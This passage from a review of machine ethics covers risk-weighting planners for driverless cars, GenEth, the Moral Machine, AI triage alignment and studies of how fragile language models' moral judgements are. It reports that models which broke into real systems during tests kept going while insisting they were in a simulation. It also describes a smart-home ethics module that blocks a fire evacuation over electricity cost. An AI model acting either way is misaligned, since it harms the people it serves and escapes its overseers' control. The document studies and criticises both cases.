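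Geisslinger designed an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to find out how people prefer to weight the principles for dividing risk. Each of its nine questions offers two ways to divide risk between two unnamed people. Respondents judge as outsiders, and unlike the much larger Moral Machine survey, the questions do not mention age or social status. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. The second option gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. Total risk is the same in both, so the choice suggests whether a respondent cares more about limiting the worst possible injury (the first option) or about equality (the second).

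This is a clever way to turn moral opinions into numbers for a planner. But Geisslinger aimed for only about 200 participants, and anyone could take part. Such a group can test the method, but it has no authority to set a rule for everyone on the road. It would be better for a regulator who answers to cyclists as well as car owners to set the rule, perhaps using such surveys as evidence.

### Results in simulation

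Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights and tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner created much less risk for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a crash hurts them more.

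The ethical planner minimises risk as its own formulas define it, so some improvement on that measure was almost guaranteed. The simulated crashes are a better test. They broadly fitted the pattern, but the total harm to road users outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable errors in the risk estimates and to the small number of crashes. The study therefore provides good evidence that the planner divides estimated risk differently, but weak evidence that it would prevent injuries.

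The simulated road users followed fixed courses and did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. In February 2023, their university, TUM, announced plans to try the software on public roads in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car's software may rate the manoeuvre as safe based on the car's planned path, but it may not look safe to the other driver, who doesn't know what the car will do next. Part of the objection is unfair, because the harm formula already accounts for the fact that a collision may injure one party much more than the other. But the planner does leave out other people's uncertainty about the car, and a surprised driver may brake or swerve.

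Their own planner estimates this uncertainty and can minimise the car's risk, everyone else's, or both together. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising both rather than only the car's risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it greatly increased the car's own. The researchers chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, and here too the other road users did not react. The percentages are changes in calculated risk, not a forecast of injuries.

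### Discounting the risk of people at fault

In the example of the cyclist and the truck, suppose the cyclist has just ridden through a red light and the planner sets *r* at 0.5. The penalty is now 0.0085*a* + 0.028*b* for path A and 0.0135*a* for path B. The planner gives the cyclist more room only if *b* is more than about 18% of *a*, compared with 7% before.

The Munich planner assigns responsibility for three reasons. A road user may have broken a traffic rule, which the planner detects by checking whether the collision would happen outside the area where that person could legally go. A driver may have had more room to avoid the crash, as in most rear-end collisions. Motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility whatever they do, because their mass makes them dangerous, which favours cyclists and pedestrians.

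The best argument for the discount is that it is fair to people who did nothing wrong. If a cyclist jumps a red light, it seems unjust to move the danger onto a pedestrian waiting on the pavement. Hölzer cites a survey by Bigman and Gray in which 53.1% of participants preferred to spare people who obeyed the rules, even when they could choose equal treatment. Geisslinger and colleagues also hope the discount will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of driverless cars just because they know the cars will stop.

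The deterrent effect is doubtful, since few pedestrians will know what value of *r* a car uses, and the car will still try to stop. The planner also detects that someone has broken a rule but not why. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a careless pedestrian and one who runs into the road to escape an attacker. A small child who runs after a ball is not to blame either, but the planner could discount the child's risk in the same way. Even when an adult is plainly at fault, the usual penalty for jumping a red light is a fine, not a greater chance of serious injury.

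Geisslinger accepts that many people may see the discount as a punishment. He prefers to describe it as a duty to avoid collisions, like the duty to give way, but the effect on the cyclist is the same. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo's comment *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) objects more broadly that the planner takes some principles out of context and that some may directly oppose each other. The discount is a clear case of such a conflict, because it reduces the protection that the principle of equality gives the cyclist.

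A narrower rule could protect the pedestrian on the pavement without judging who is at fault. UN Regulation 157 already forbids a car from swerving into another road user to avoid a crash, regardless of who caused the danger. The discount would still matter when two people are already in danger and only one of them caused it. Geisslinger leaves the values of *r* for future research.

### Estimating harm from crash data

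Biases in the crash data behind the harm formula can affect the car's decisions. Geisslinger found that impacts on the driver's side looked worse in the crash records than the same impacts on the passenger side, because every moving car has a driver while the passenger seat is often empty. A planner that used the raw result would have steered crashes towards the passenger side. Geisslinger corrected this by treating both sides alike, but a less obvious bias could go unnoticed.

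The formula deliberately estimates only the chance of at least a serious injury, without ranking death above a lifelong disability. It also ignores age, in keeping with the view of ethics committees that a car should not treat people differently because of personal characteristics. But an 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to be seriously injured in the same collision, so the planner underestimates the older person's risk. Adding age would make the estimate more accurate and might give older people more protection, but the same information could be used to give their lives less weight than younger people's.

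The formulas also count each vehicle as one road user, however many people are inside. A bus with 40 passengers counts the same as a cyclist, so the "total" risk is not a total over people. Correcting this would require counting the people on the bus. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot always count people accurately, and that children are harder to detect because they are small. The Munich planner's probabilities cover only uncertainty about where other road users will go, not about whether the car has detected them.

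### Supervision by human reasons

A different approach, drawn from work on meaningful human control, checks the car's behaviour while it drives. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) explains that such control has two conditions. The tracking condition requires a machine's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for that behaviour can be traced to at least one person.

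*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns the tracking condition into software. The software continually scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 against the wishes of three people: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants safety and comfort, and a driver who wants to save time. The driver's score, for example, starts to fall once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. If any score drops below 0.7, the software signals the planner to look for another path.

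In a simulated test, a car came up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road where traffic rules prohibited it from using the other lane. Without supervision, it stayed behind and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With supervision, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then found a path through the oncoming lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and finished in 18 seconds.

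Many people would have overtaken too. Suryana and colleagues cite *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), in which experts preferred a car in this position to pass gently and return promptly to its lane. But the car broke a traffic rule because the driver was impatient, and the cyclist's score fell as the car passed. With the published settings, and after correcting a reversed sign in the formula, the cyclist's score is below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres. Any pass on an ordinary two-lane road would therefore fail the cyclist's test. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the software detects conflicts between people's reasons but does not resolve them.

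A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), scores whole paths. With equal weights for the three people, the overtaking path that left the cyclist the least room scored highest, and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. With other weights, other paths scored highest. The scoring penalizes lopsided weights, but the penalty multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it cannot change which path wins. The method usefully shows the trade-off, but someone still has to set the weights, as with the Munich planner.

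The software responds to formulas that engineers wrote on behalf of the cyclist and the policymaker, without input from either, so the car still decides the case by itself. A warning that arrives after 11.5 seconds is too late to help in a sudden crash, though better everyday choices could keep a car out of some emergencies.

### Whether driverless services disclose their weights

Anyone can download the Munich planner's code, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, and compare its "ethical", "ego" and "standard" settings. It is unclear whether any driverless taxi service discloses how it weighs a passenger's risk against a cyclist's. The studies by Geisslinger, Tolksdorf and Suryana do not mention one that does.

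Some companies may have no explicit weights to publish. *CARE-Drive* (2026) notes that end-to-end driving models, which learn to turn camera images directly into driving decisions, do not expose intermediate steps that people could compare with human reasons. Such a model still divides risk whenever it sets how closely it passes a cyclist, but the balance results from its training as a whole and is not recorded in any single number.

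*CARE-Drive* therefore tests these models from outside, by checking whether their decisions change consistently when the researchers supply explicit human reasons. A regulator could test any driverless car similarly, running it through the same set of scenarios and measuring how much room it gives cyclists, pedestrians and trucks. That would show much of how the car divides risk in practice, even if its maker kept the software secret.

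## Learning moral judgement from people

Someone has to write down the priorities for both the Munich planner and the emergency-landing software, either as weights or as a ranking. People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the principle behind their judgement, so several research groups have tried to teach machines from people's verdicts. Depending on the method, the machine learns a written principle, a set of numerical weights, or only how to produce verdicts.

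### A principle from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with medicine. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes two of their early programs. MedEthEx gave advice on dilemmas in medical ethics, and EthEl reminded elderly patients to take their medication. In both programs, no single duty always overrides the others, and the programs learned from examples when one action should take precedence over another.

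*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other fields, including driving. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and scores how far each action satisfies a duty (a positive number) or violates it (a negative number). In one case, a person driving alone is heading for a bale of hay and cannot change lanes. The driver has started to brake, but a vehicle close behind will hit the car if the car brakes suddenly. The dilemma is whether the car should take control.

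| Duty | Car takes control | Driver keeps control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The verdict is that the car should take control. GenEth then looks for a principle that fits this case and the others:

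1. It reverses each case to make a counterexample. If taking control is better here, then leaving the driver in control is not.
2. It starts with a principle so general that it accepts every claim that one action is better than another.
3. It raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle rejects all the counterexamples. If this also excludes a genuine case, GenEth adds another clause to cover it.

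When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to supply a missing feature or a finer scale.

From six driving cases, GenEth produced a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

- It does better at staying in lane.
- It does better at preventing collisions.
- It does better at preventing imminent harm.
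- It does better at keeping to the speed limit, and is at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

In another of the six cases, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Slowing the car down would improve its score on the speed limit by 2 but worsen its score on harm by 2, so the fourth clause does not apply and the car does not intervene. The program reached this subtle result after starting with no information about driving.

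The first clause, however, considers only whether the car stays in its lane. Suppose a driver swerves over the line to avoid a child, and the car could steer back. Steering back satisfies the first clause because it keeps the car in its lane better, while letting the driver swerve satisfies the third because it prevents harm better. The principle therefore rates each action as preferable to the other and gives the car no reason to spare the child. Anderson and Anderson accept that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle. Adding this case would fix the fault, but someone has to think of it first, as with the home-care robot's rules.

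To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists and compared their answers with the program's. The questions covered driving, search and rescue, reminding patients about medication, and whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's, and on each question a majority of the ethicists gave the same answer as the program. These results somewhat overstate GenEth's performance, because about 60% of the questions came from the cases it had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. Without that person, agreement was about 85%.

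GenEth's main advantage is that anyone can read its principle and trace each clause to the cases it was learned from. Dennis and Fisher describe a later use in which a system continually compares its possible actions on eight features, such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy, and can explain each choice in those terms. But the system still needs a score for each action on each feature. In the hay-bale case, the car must detect the vehicle behind and estimate what braking will do, and GenEth leaves such questions of probability to other parts of the controller.

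Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Under this limit, a car could take control before it hit a bale of hay, but it could not choose between its occupant and a pedestrian unless ethicists first agreed on the answer.

### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put those contested choices to the public in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Their website, which opened in June 2016, shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed and which can either stay on course or swerve. Each option kills one group of one to five characters and spares another, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

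A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 focus on differences in the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species or number. The software also randomly varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because so many features vary at once, the researchers could estimate separately how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared.

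The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Visitors only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

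About 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed the direction of any preference. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their preferences and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker.
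- The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories once under French rule. It had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing people over pets.

Visitors from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for people of high status. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

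Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their visitors were self-selected and may not represent the populations of their countries. Like trolley cases, the dilemmas leave out uncertainty, since every character's age is known and every death is certain.

### Letting millions of people vote

The experiment was meant to study people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from the same website to automate the decision. They started from 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people. For each person, their program learned a list of weights, *β*, for features such as the number and age of the victims. If *x* and *z* are the lists of features of two outcomes, the probability that the person prefers *x* is

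P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

Here *β* · (*x* − *z*) is the weighted difference between the outcomes, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns that difference into a probability. A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the program combines them beforehand into a single set of weights.

Suppose the combined weights are a hypothetical 1.2 for sparing a child and 0.4 for sparing an elderly person. Sparing one child scores 1.2 and sparing two elderly people scores 0.8. The difference is 0.4, and Φ(0.4) is about 0.66, so the model predicts that about 66% of voters would spare the child. The car therefore spares the child, and the two elderly people die. Four elderly people would be needed to reverse the result.

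Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, the outcome with the highest score wins under all the common voting rules. The car therefore only has to compare scores, and its designers don't have to decide which voting rule is fairest. However, the proof assumes that voters' preferences vary in the same way around one shared set of scores. If opinion divides into groups, as the three clusters of countries suggest, the combined weights may be a compromise that matches hardly anyone's views.

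Under the proposal, the vote would decide only when every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter. In 2017 the German ethics commission on automated driving said that the law should prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. If a legislature adopted that rule, it would override a vote in favour of the child.

### Whether a popular preference is right

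*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using such data to test whether an algorithm decides ethically. The test would measure how closely the algorithm matches the survey average, using the survey as a proxy for moral facts. Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to save executives over homeless people, so a car that did the same would score well.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that the voting system's designers call its decisions credible without showing that they are ethical. It also points out that leaving race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas was itself an ethical choice. The designers presumably left them out because nobody should die because of their race, whatever a majority might prefer. But that moral standard did not come from the vote, and the designers should explain why they let people vote on social status.

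Defenders of the democratic approach reply that philosophers have not settled the principles either. Noothigattu and colleagues propose that when nobody can establish the correct answer, an approximation that society agrees on is the best substitute. They also cite an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes. But combining views cannot remove a prejudice that most voters share, and the preference for people of high status looks like one.

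Awad and colleagues make a more modest case. They say public preferences need not be the main authority, but engineers and ethicists cannot set the rules alone, because people who find the rules repugnant will not buy driverless cars or tolerate them on the road. For example, a government that declines to favour children should expect a backlash the first time a car kills a child to save an adult.

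This is a strong argument for consulting the public before making a rule, but a much weaker one for using learned weights to decide each crash. Citizens who discuss a rule can hear from people it would endanger, and a court can strike it down if it discriminates. The choices a visitor makes by clicking through 13 cartoons in a few minutes go through neither discussion nor court review. Legislators can best use the survey to learn which rules they will have to defend.

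### Matching a medic's priorities

In its In the Moment programme, DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants an algorithm to make the decision that a particular trusted expert would make, rather than one based on average opinion. The agency hypothesises that people will be more willing to delegate hard decisions to a machine that shares their priorities (DARPA, *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). It is interested in decisions on which experts disagree, and its main example is battlefield triage. In its original plan, DARPA (2022) called for a numerical score of how closely a person and an algorithm are aligned, and for a separate team to provide legal and ethical expertise.

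The researchers first give a medic a series of triage scenarios and score the answers on a few attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- Merit focus is how far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far they favour patients from their own military unit.
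- Personal safety is how far they put their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay is how far they prefer looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how one of the programme's contractors matches an algorithm to these scores. A language model rates how strongly each possible action reflects each attribute, and a simple calculation then picks the action whose ratings are closest to the medic's scores. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for merit focus, and the model rates treating an injured attacker at 0.2 and treating the victim at 0.9. The distances are 0.6 and 0.1, so the algorithm chooses to treat the victim. The decision is easier to inspect because the language model doesn't choose the action itself, although the ratings still come from the model.

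An earlier version described the desired attribute in the model's instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that has injured a thief and, less badly, a person who tried to stop him. Without further instructions, the language model Mistral-7B chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When told to give weight to moral desert, it chose the other person, on the grounds that he had more "moral merit".

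Ravichandran and colleagues tested four general language models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families on triage scenarios with six attributes. Without instructions, the models matched the target about 50% of the time, the score a model gets if it makes the same choice whether the target is high or low. With instructions, the average rose to between 66% and 75%. Kaleido-XXL, a model built to assess values, reached 83% but only 50% on fairness, so even the best model would often choose differently from the medic it was meant to imitate.

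McVay and colleagues report the programme's fullest results with people, from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Participants saw decisions by algorithms that matched their own priorities to different degrees and rated their trust in each. Given a choice between an aligned and an unaligned algorithm, those willing to delegate chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The correlation between alignment and trust was statistically significant but weak (0.23), with alignment accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust.

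Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the programme's target as raising the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. McVay and colleagues measured something narrower, the choice between two algorithms. A medic could choose the aligned algorithm every time and still prefer to hand the patient to a colleague.

*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes a similar trial with British military medics in October 2025. The medics reviewed the responses of a supposed lead medic and decided whether to delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Withholding this prevents attitudes to AI from distorting the answers, but those attitudes would matter in real use. Dstl's announcement in March 2026 gave no results.

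More fundamentally, the programme measures whether people trust a decision, not whether the decision is right. A medic who favours his own unit would get an algorithm that does the same, and would probably trust it. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for the wounded. Favouring one's own unit might be defensible when patients have comparable injuries, which is how Dstl framed that question. In the thief's case the injuries were not comparable, and the algorithm that followed its instructions treated the less urgent patient first.

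The best argument for the programme is that good medics disagree and a machine must follow someone's priorities. Matching it to an experienced person whom others trust is better than leaving those priorities to chance in its training. It also makes clear whose priorities they are. Commanders could keep these advantages and avoid the worst cases by having the algorithm match a medic only on attributes that the law leaves open.

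### Verdicts without a stated principle

Delphi also learned from people's moral judgements. It takes a description in ordinary language and produces a verdict, but it has no readable principle like GenEth's or short list of weights like the voting system's. Today's general-purpose language models work the same way, though they learn mostly from text not written as moral instruction, and people then shape their answers with further training. Researchers have to work out from these models' answers which factors influence the verdicts and how strongly.

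In a medical triage task in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, assessed written cases and decided which patients needed emergency care. It missed 58% of the emergencies and wrongly referred 8% of the other patients. Few doctors would accept missing that many emergencies to keep unnecessary referrals low.

This was partly because nobody had told the model how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to make an unnecessary referral. Suppose it is *k* times as bad, and *p* is the probability that the patient has an emergency. Under decision theory, the model should refer the patient whenever *p* is more than 1/(*k* + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. Without a stated *k*, the model behaved as if it had its own value, which the researchers could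 estimate from its decisions. When they stated the priorities in plain language, capable models' decisions moved closer to those priorities.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a model in a hospital, because writing a sentence is easier than designing a new training programme. It also means that a person must again make the moral decision, because whoever writes the sentence has to choose how many unnecessary referrals to accept to avoid one missed heart attack.

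### Details that should not matter

A model may give acceptable answers for irrelevant reasons. Researchers can test for this by changing one detail of a scenario at a time. The order of treatment should probably change if a casualty stops breathing, but it should not change if the only difference is the colour of the casualty's jacket.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) applies the second half of this test. The researchers collected 60 emotionally charged images and short narratives and inserted them into standard moral questions to which they were irrelevant. In some cases these distractors shifted the models' judgements by 30% or more, even where the right answer was clear. People have the same weakness, and the researchers cite studies in which background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls affected moral judgements. But supporters of ethics modules,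 such as Arkin, hope that a machine will stay calm where a person would not, and an accident scene is full of upsetting details that have no bearing on whom to treat first.

Wording can also affect a model's moral judgement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The researchers altered the posts and the way they presented them, then checked whether each model still blamed the same person. They also measured how often each model changed its verdict on an unaltered post, since some verdicts would have changed anyway. They concluded that the models' moral judgements were fragile. The posts describe everyday quarrels rather than emergencies, and newer models may be steadier, as all four were more than a year old by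 the end of 2026.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers asked each question in three forms, with the options in both orders, ten times each, so that quirks of phrasing would not decide the result. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for most of the study and found that switching it on made only a marginal difference. Extra time to think, which Formosa and Ryan expect to be a computer's advantage over a driver, may therefore do little to change how a model responds to context.

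### Inaction and consistency

People often judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tests whether language models share it. Each dilemma appears in two frames, and a model shows the bias if it answers "no" in both. All eight models showed the bias, though to very different degrees.

A tendency to say "no" would do little harm in Arkin's governor, but it could be disastrous in an aircraft running out of fuel. *OMIT the Action* also reports a partial remedy. The models were less biased and more consistent when the prompt encouraged them to consider moral principles before answering. This seems at odds with the study of 22 models, in which reasoning had only a marginal effect. Perhaps a model needs to be pointed towards the relevant principles, and more reasoning of any other kind does not help.

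Consistency matters because nobody could plan around a triage system that ranked the same two patients differently from one minute to the next, but a consistent system can still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines models trained on moral argument. The researchers used another model, Gemma-4 31B, to extract dilemmas from four classic books. A logic program then checked whether each dilemma was genuine, meaning that the situation was compatible with either of two duties alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers combined each of these with five ethical outlooks, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 training prompts.

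The training rewarded the model using its own assessments, and the paper's title describes the outcome as "decisive but pliable". That combination is worrying in an emergency because the machine would act quickly, but a frightened bystander or someone with bad intentions might talk it into a different choice. GenEth's principle is much cruder, but arguing with it cannot change its verdict on the bale of hay.

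### Models that act

In almost all these tests, a model judges a written description. A controller has to work out for itself what is happening, and then act. A model told that "a person has collapsed and is not breathing" has little left to work out to recognise an emergency.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models that had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that it was not, the model generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

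Such a failure could defeat an ethics module that had passed every test of its verdicts. A rescue robot might rank casualties as a good medic would and still leave them on the ground because it had classified the disaster as a training exercise. Testing verdicts and perception separately would miss this, because an agent's goal of finishing a task can affect how it interprets the evidence. Developers would have to test the whole machine in realistic emergencies, with some signs that the danger is real and others that it is not.

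## Why moral judgement is hard to encode

Realistic tests are also necessary when a machine follows principles that people wrote. Dennis and Fisher learned this from a smart home that controls the lights and can try to evacuate the residents. In a fire after dark, it should turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. Its ethics module rejected this plan because leaving the lights on wastes a little electricity.

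### The smart home that would not evacuate

The module applied the principle of double effect. Its model of the house links causes to effects:

- If the house turns on the lights, the lights are on.
- If the lights are on or it is daylight, people can see.
- If the house attempts an evacuation and people can see, they leave.
- If people leave, or there is no danger in the house, they are safe.

Each consequence can have a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. People being safe is worth 10, and the lights being on is worth −1. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. A choice is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

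1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Turning on the lights and evacuating has a total of 10 − 1 = 9, so the good far outweighs the bad. The plan still fails because it violates the ban on bad means. To test whether one thing is a means to another, the software removes the first from the model and recalculates. Without the lights, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The lights being on is therefore a bad consequence that is a means to a good one.

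The other choices fail too. Evacuating in the dark gets nobody out and totals 0, turning on the lights alone totals −1, and doing neither totals 0. The module permits none of the choices, so the residents stay in the burning house.

In the published example, the plan also breaks the two conditions about intentions, because Dennis and Fisher list the lights being on, but not safety, as an intended consequence. A better list of intentions would fix this, but the plan would still break the ban on bad means, the only failure they discuss, so the evacuation would still be blocked.

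At first, they and their colleagues could not agree on a solution. They now lean towards attaching the cost to the use of electricity, which is a further effect of the lights being on. If the software removes the electricity cost from the model, people can still see, so the cost becomes a permissible side effect. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) had already attached the cost to electricity in a similar example.

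This repair fails in a fuller version of the model, presented in slides from AI4Industry (2023), where people leaving the house also has a utility of −1. Nobody can escape the fire without leaving, so the evacuation would still be forbidden after the designers had moved the negative utility of the lights.

The same repair could also excuse too much. In the bridge version of the trolley case, a programmer could record that the bystander's body stops the trolley, mark this event as neutral, and list his death as a further effect. If the software then removed his death from the model, the trolley would still stop, so his death would count as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the means that the two are hard to separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, no clear solution has emerged.

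A better repair would return to the principle's original purpose, which is to restrict grave harms such as killing. According to the encyclopedia, a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life, and a dentist may cause pain to find out where a tooth hurts. The smart home's designers had turned the restriction into a ban on using any harm at all as a means. They could instead ban only harms above a certain size. Someone would have to set the limit, but under almost any limit the home would let people out during a fire.

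The principle is probably worth repairing, because it matches many people's judgements. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) cites a large study by Hauser and colleagues in which participants' choices in a series of dilemmas fitted the principle whatever their background or ethical outlook.

### Following the rules and having the right rules

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the system does what it is needed to do. The smart home could have passed verification, because its software applied the five conditions exactly as the designers had written them. It failed validation because those conditions and utilities produced a terrible answer.

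Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a system is not correct just because the people affected approved its values in advance. Every line of the model looks harmless, so a resident who agreed that electricity has a small cost and that good ends do not justify bad means would probably not notice that these two values together ruled out an evacuation.

Formal proofs of a machine's choices are also verification. Dennis and Fisher used model checking to show that a robot governed by Asimov's laws broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second, but this did not test whether the laws are good. *Formal Raising* (2026) makes the same qualification about the emergency-landing proof, which established that the aircraft picks the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy".

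To validate the rules, developers need situations where they already know the right answer. Dennis and Fisher tried to prove that the smart home would evacuate in every fire, day or night, whatever else was happening. A model checker can search for exceptions to such a requirement as thoroughly as it checks the code, but a person has to think of the requirement.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports that many researchers validate a system by checking whether it resolves a moral dilemma in a particular way. Dilemmas are a poor choice because people dispute the answers. A house fire is a much better test, since everyone agrees that the residents should get out. Developers can also compare a machine's choices with those of ethicists, as Anderson and Anderson did with GenEth. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) calls this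 an ethical Turing test. Its value depends on which cases it includes, and one without a fire at night would have missed the smart home's fault.

Some future machines may adapt their values to their users. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a machine could rerun a set of standard scenarios after each change and alert someone if the results conflicted with ordinary ethics. That would be a useful safeguard, as long as the machine ran the scenarios before an emergency.

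### Connecting "harm" to sensor data

The smart home's model includes the statement that there is danger in the house, but no sensor measures danger. A smoke detector responds to particles in the air, which burnt toast also produces. If the house evacuates at every alarm, it will sometimes send a frail resident into the snow when there is no fire, but if it waits for a second sensor to confirm the fire, it will sometimes wait too long. Either way, its designers have had to replace "danger" with something a sensor can detect.

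Even the data are less neutral than they look. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, point out that people select and calibrate the sensors, decide how the software interprets the readings, and choose which facts matter. For example, a home controller without a carbon monoxide sensor cannot represent the danger of that gas.

Some moral words are even harder to encode. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) discusses "thick" terms, such as "generous" and "selfish", which both describe and judge behaviour. A camera can detect that a man has kept his food to himself, but not whether he was selfish or was saving it for his daughter. Under the laws of war, an attack must not cause harm out of proportion to its military objective. Nallur doubts that any known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's governor avoids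 the problem only because people fill in a table beforehand.

Supporters can reply that a machine needs only the meanings relevant to its job. Stenseke gives the example of a toaster that senses whether bread is underdone, done or burnt, and so has a usable meaning for "this toast is bad". Nallur suggests developing a separate ethics for each field of use as a step towards ethical machines. Emergencies suit this approach fairly well because drowning and burning are easier to detect than selfishness. Medics also rely on measurable signs such as pulse and breathing when they sort casualties.

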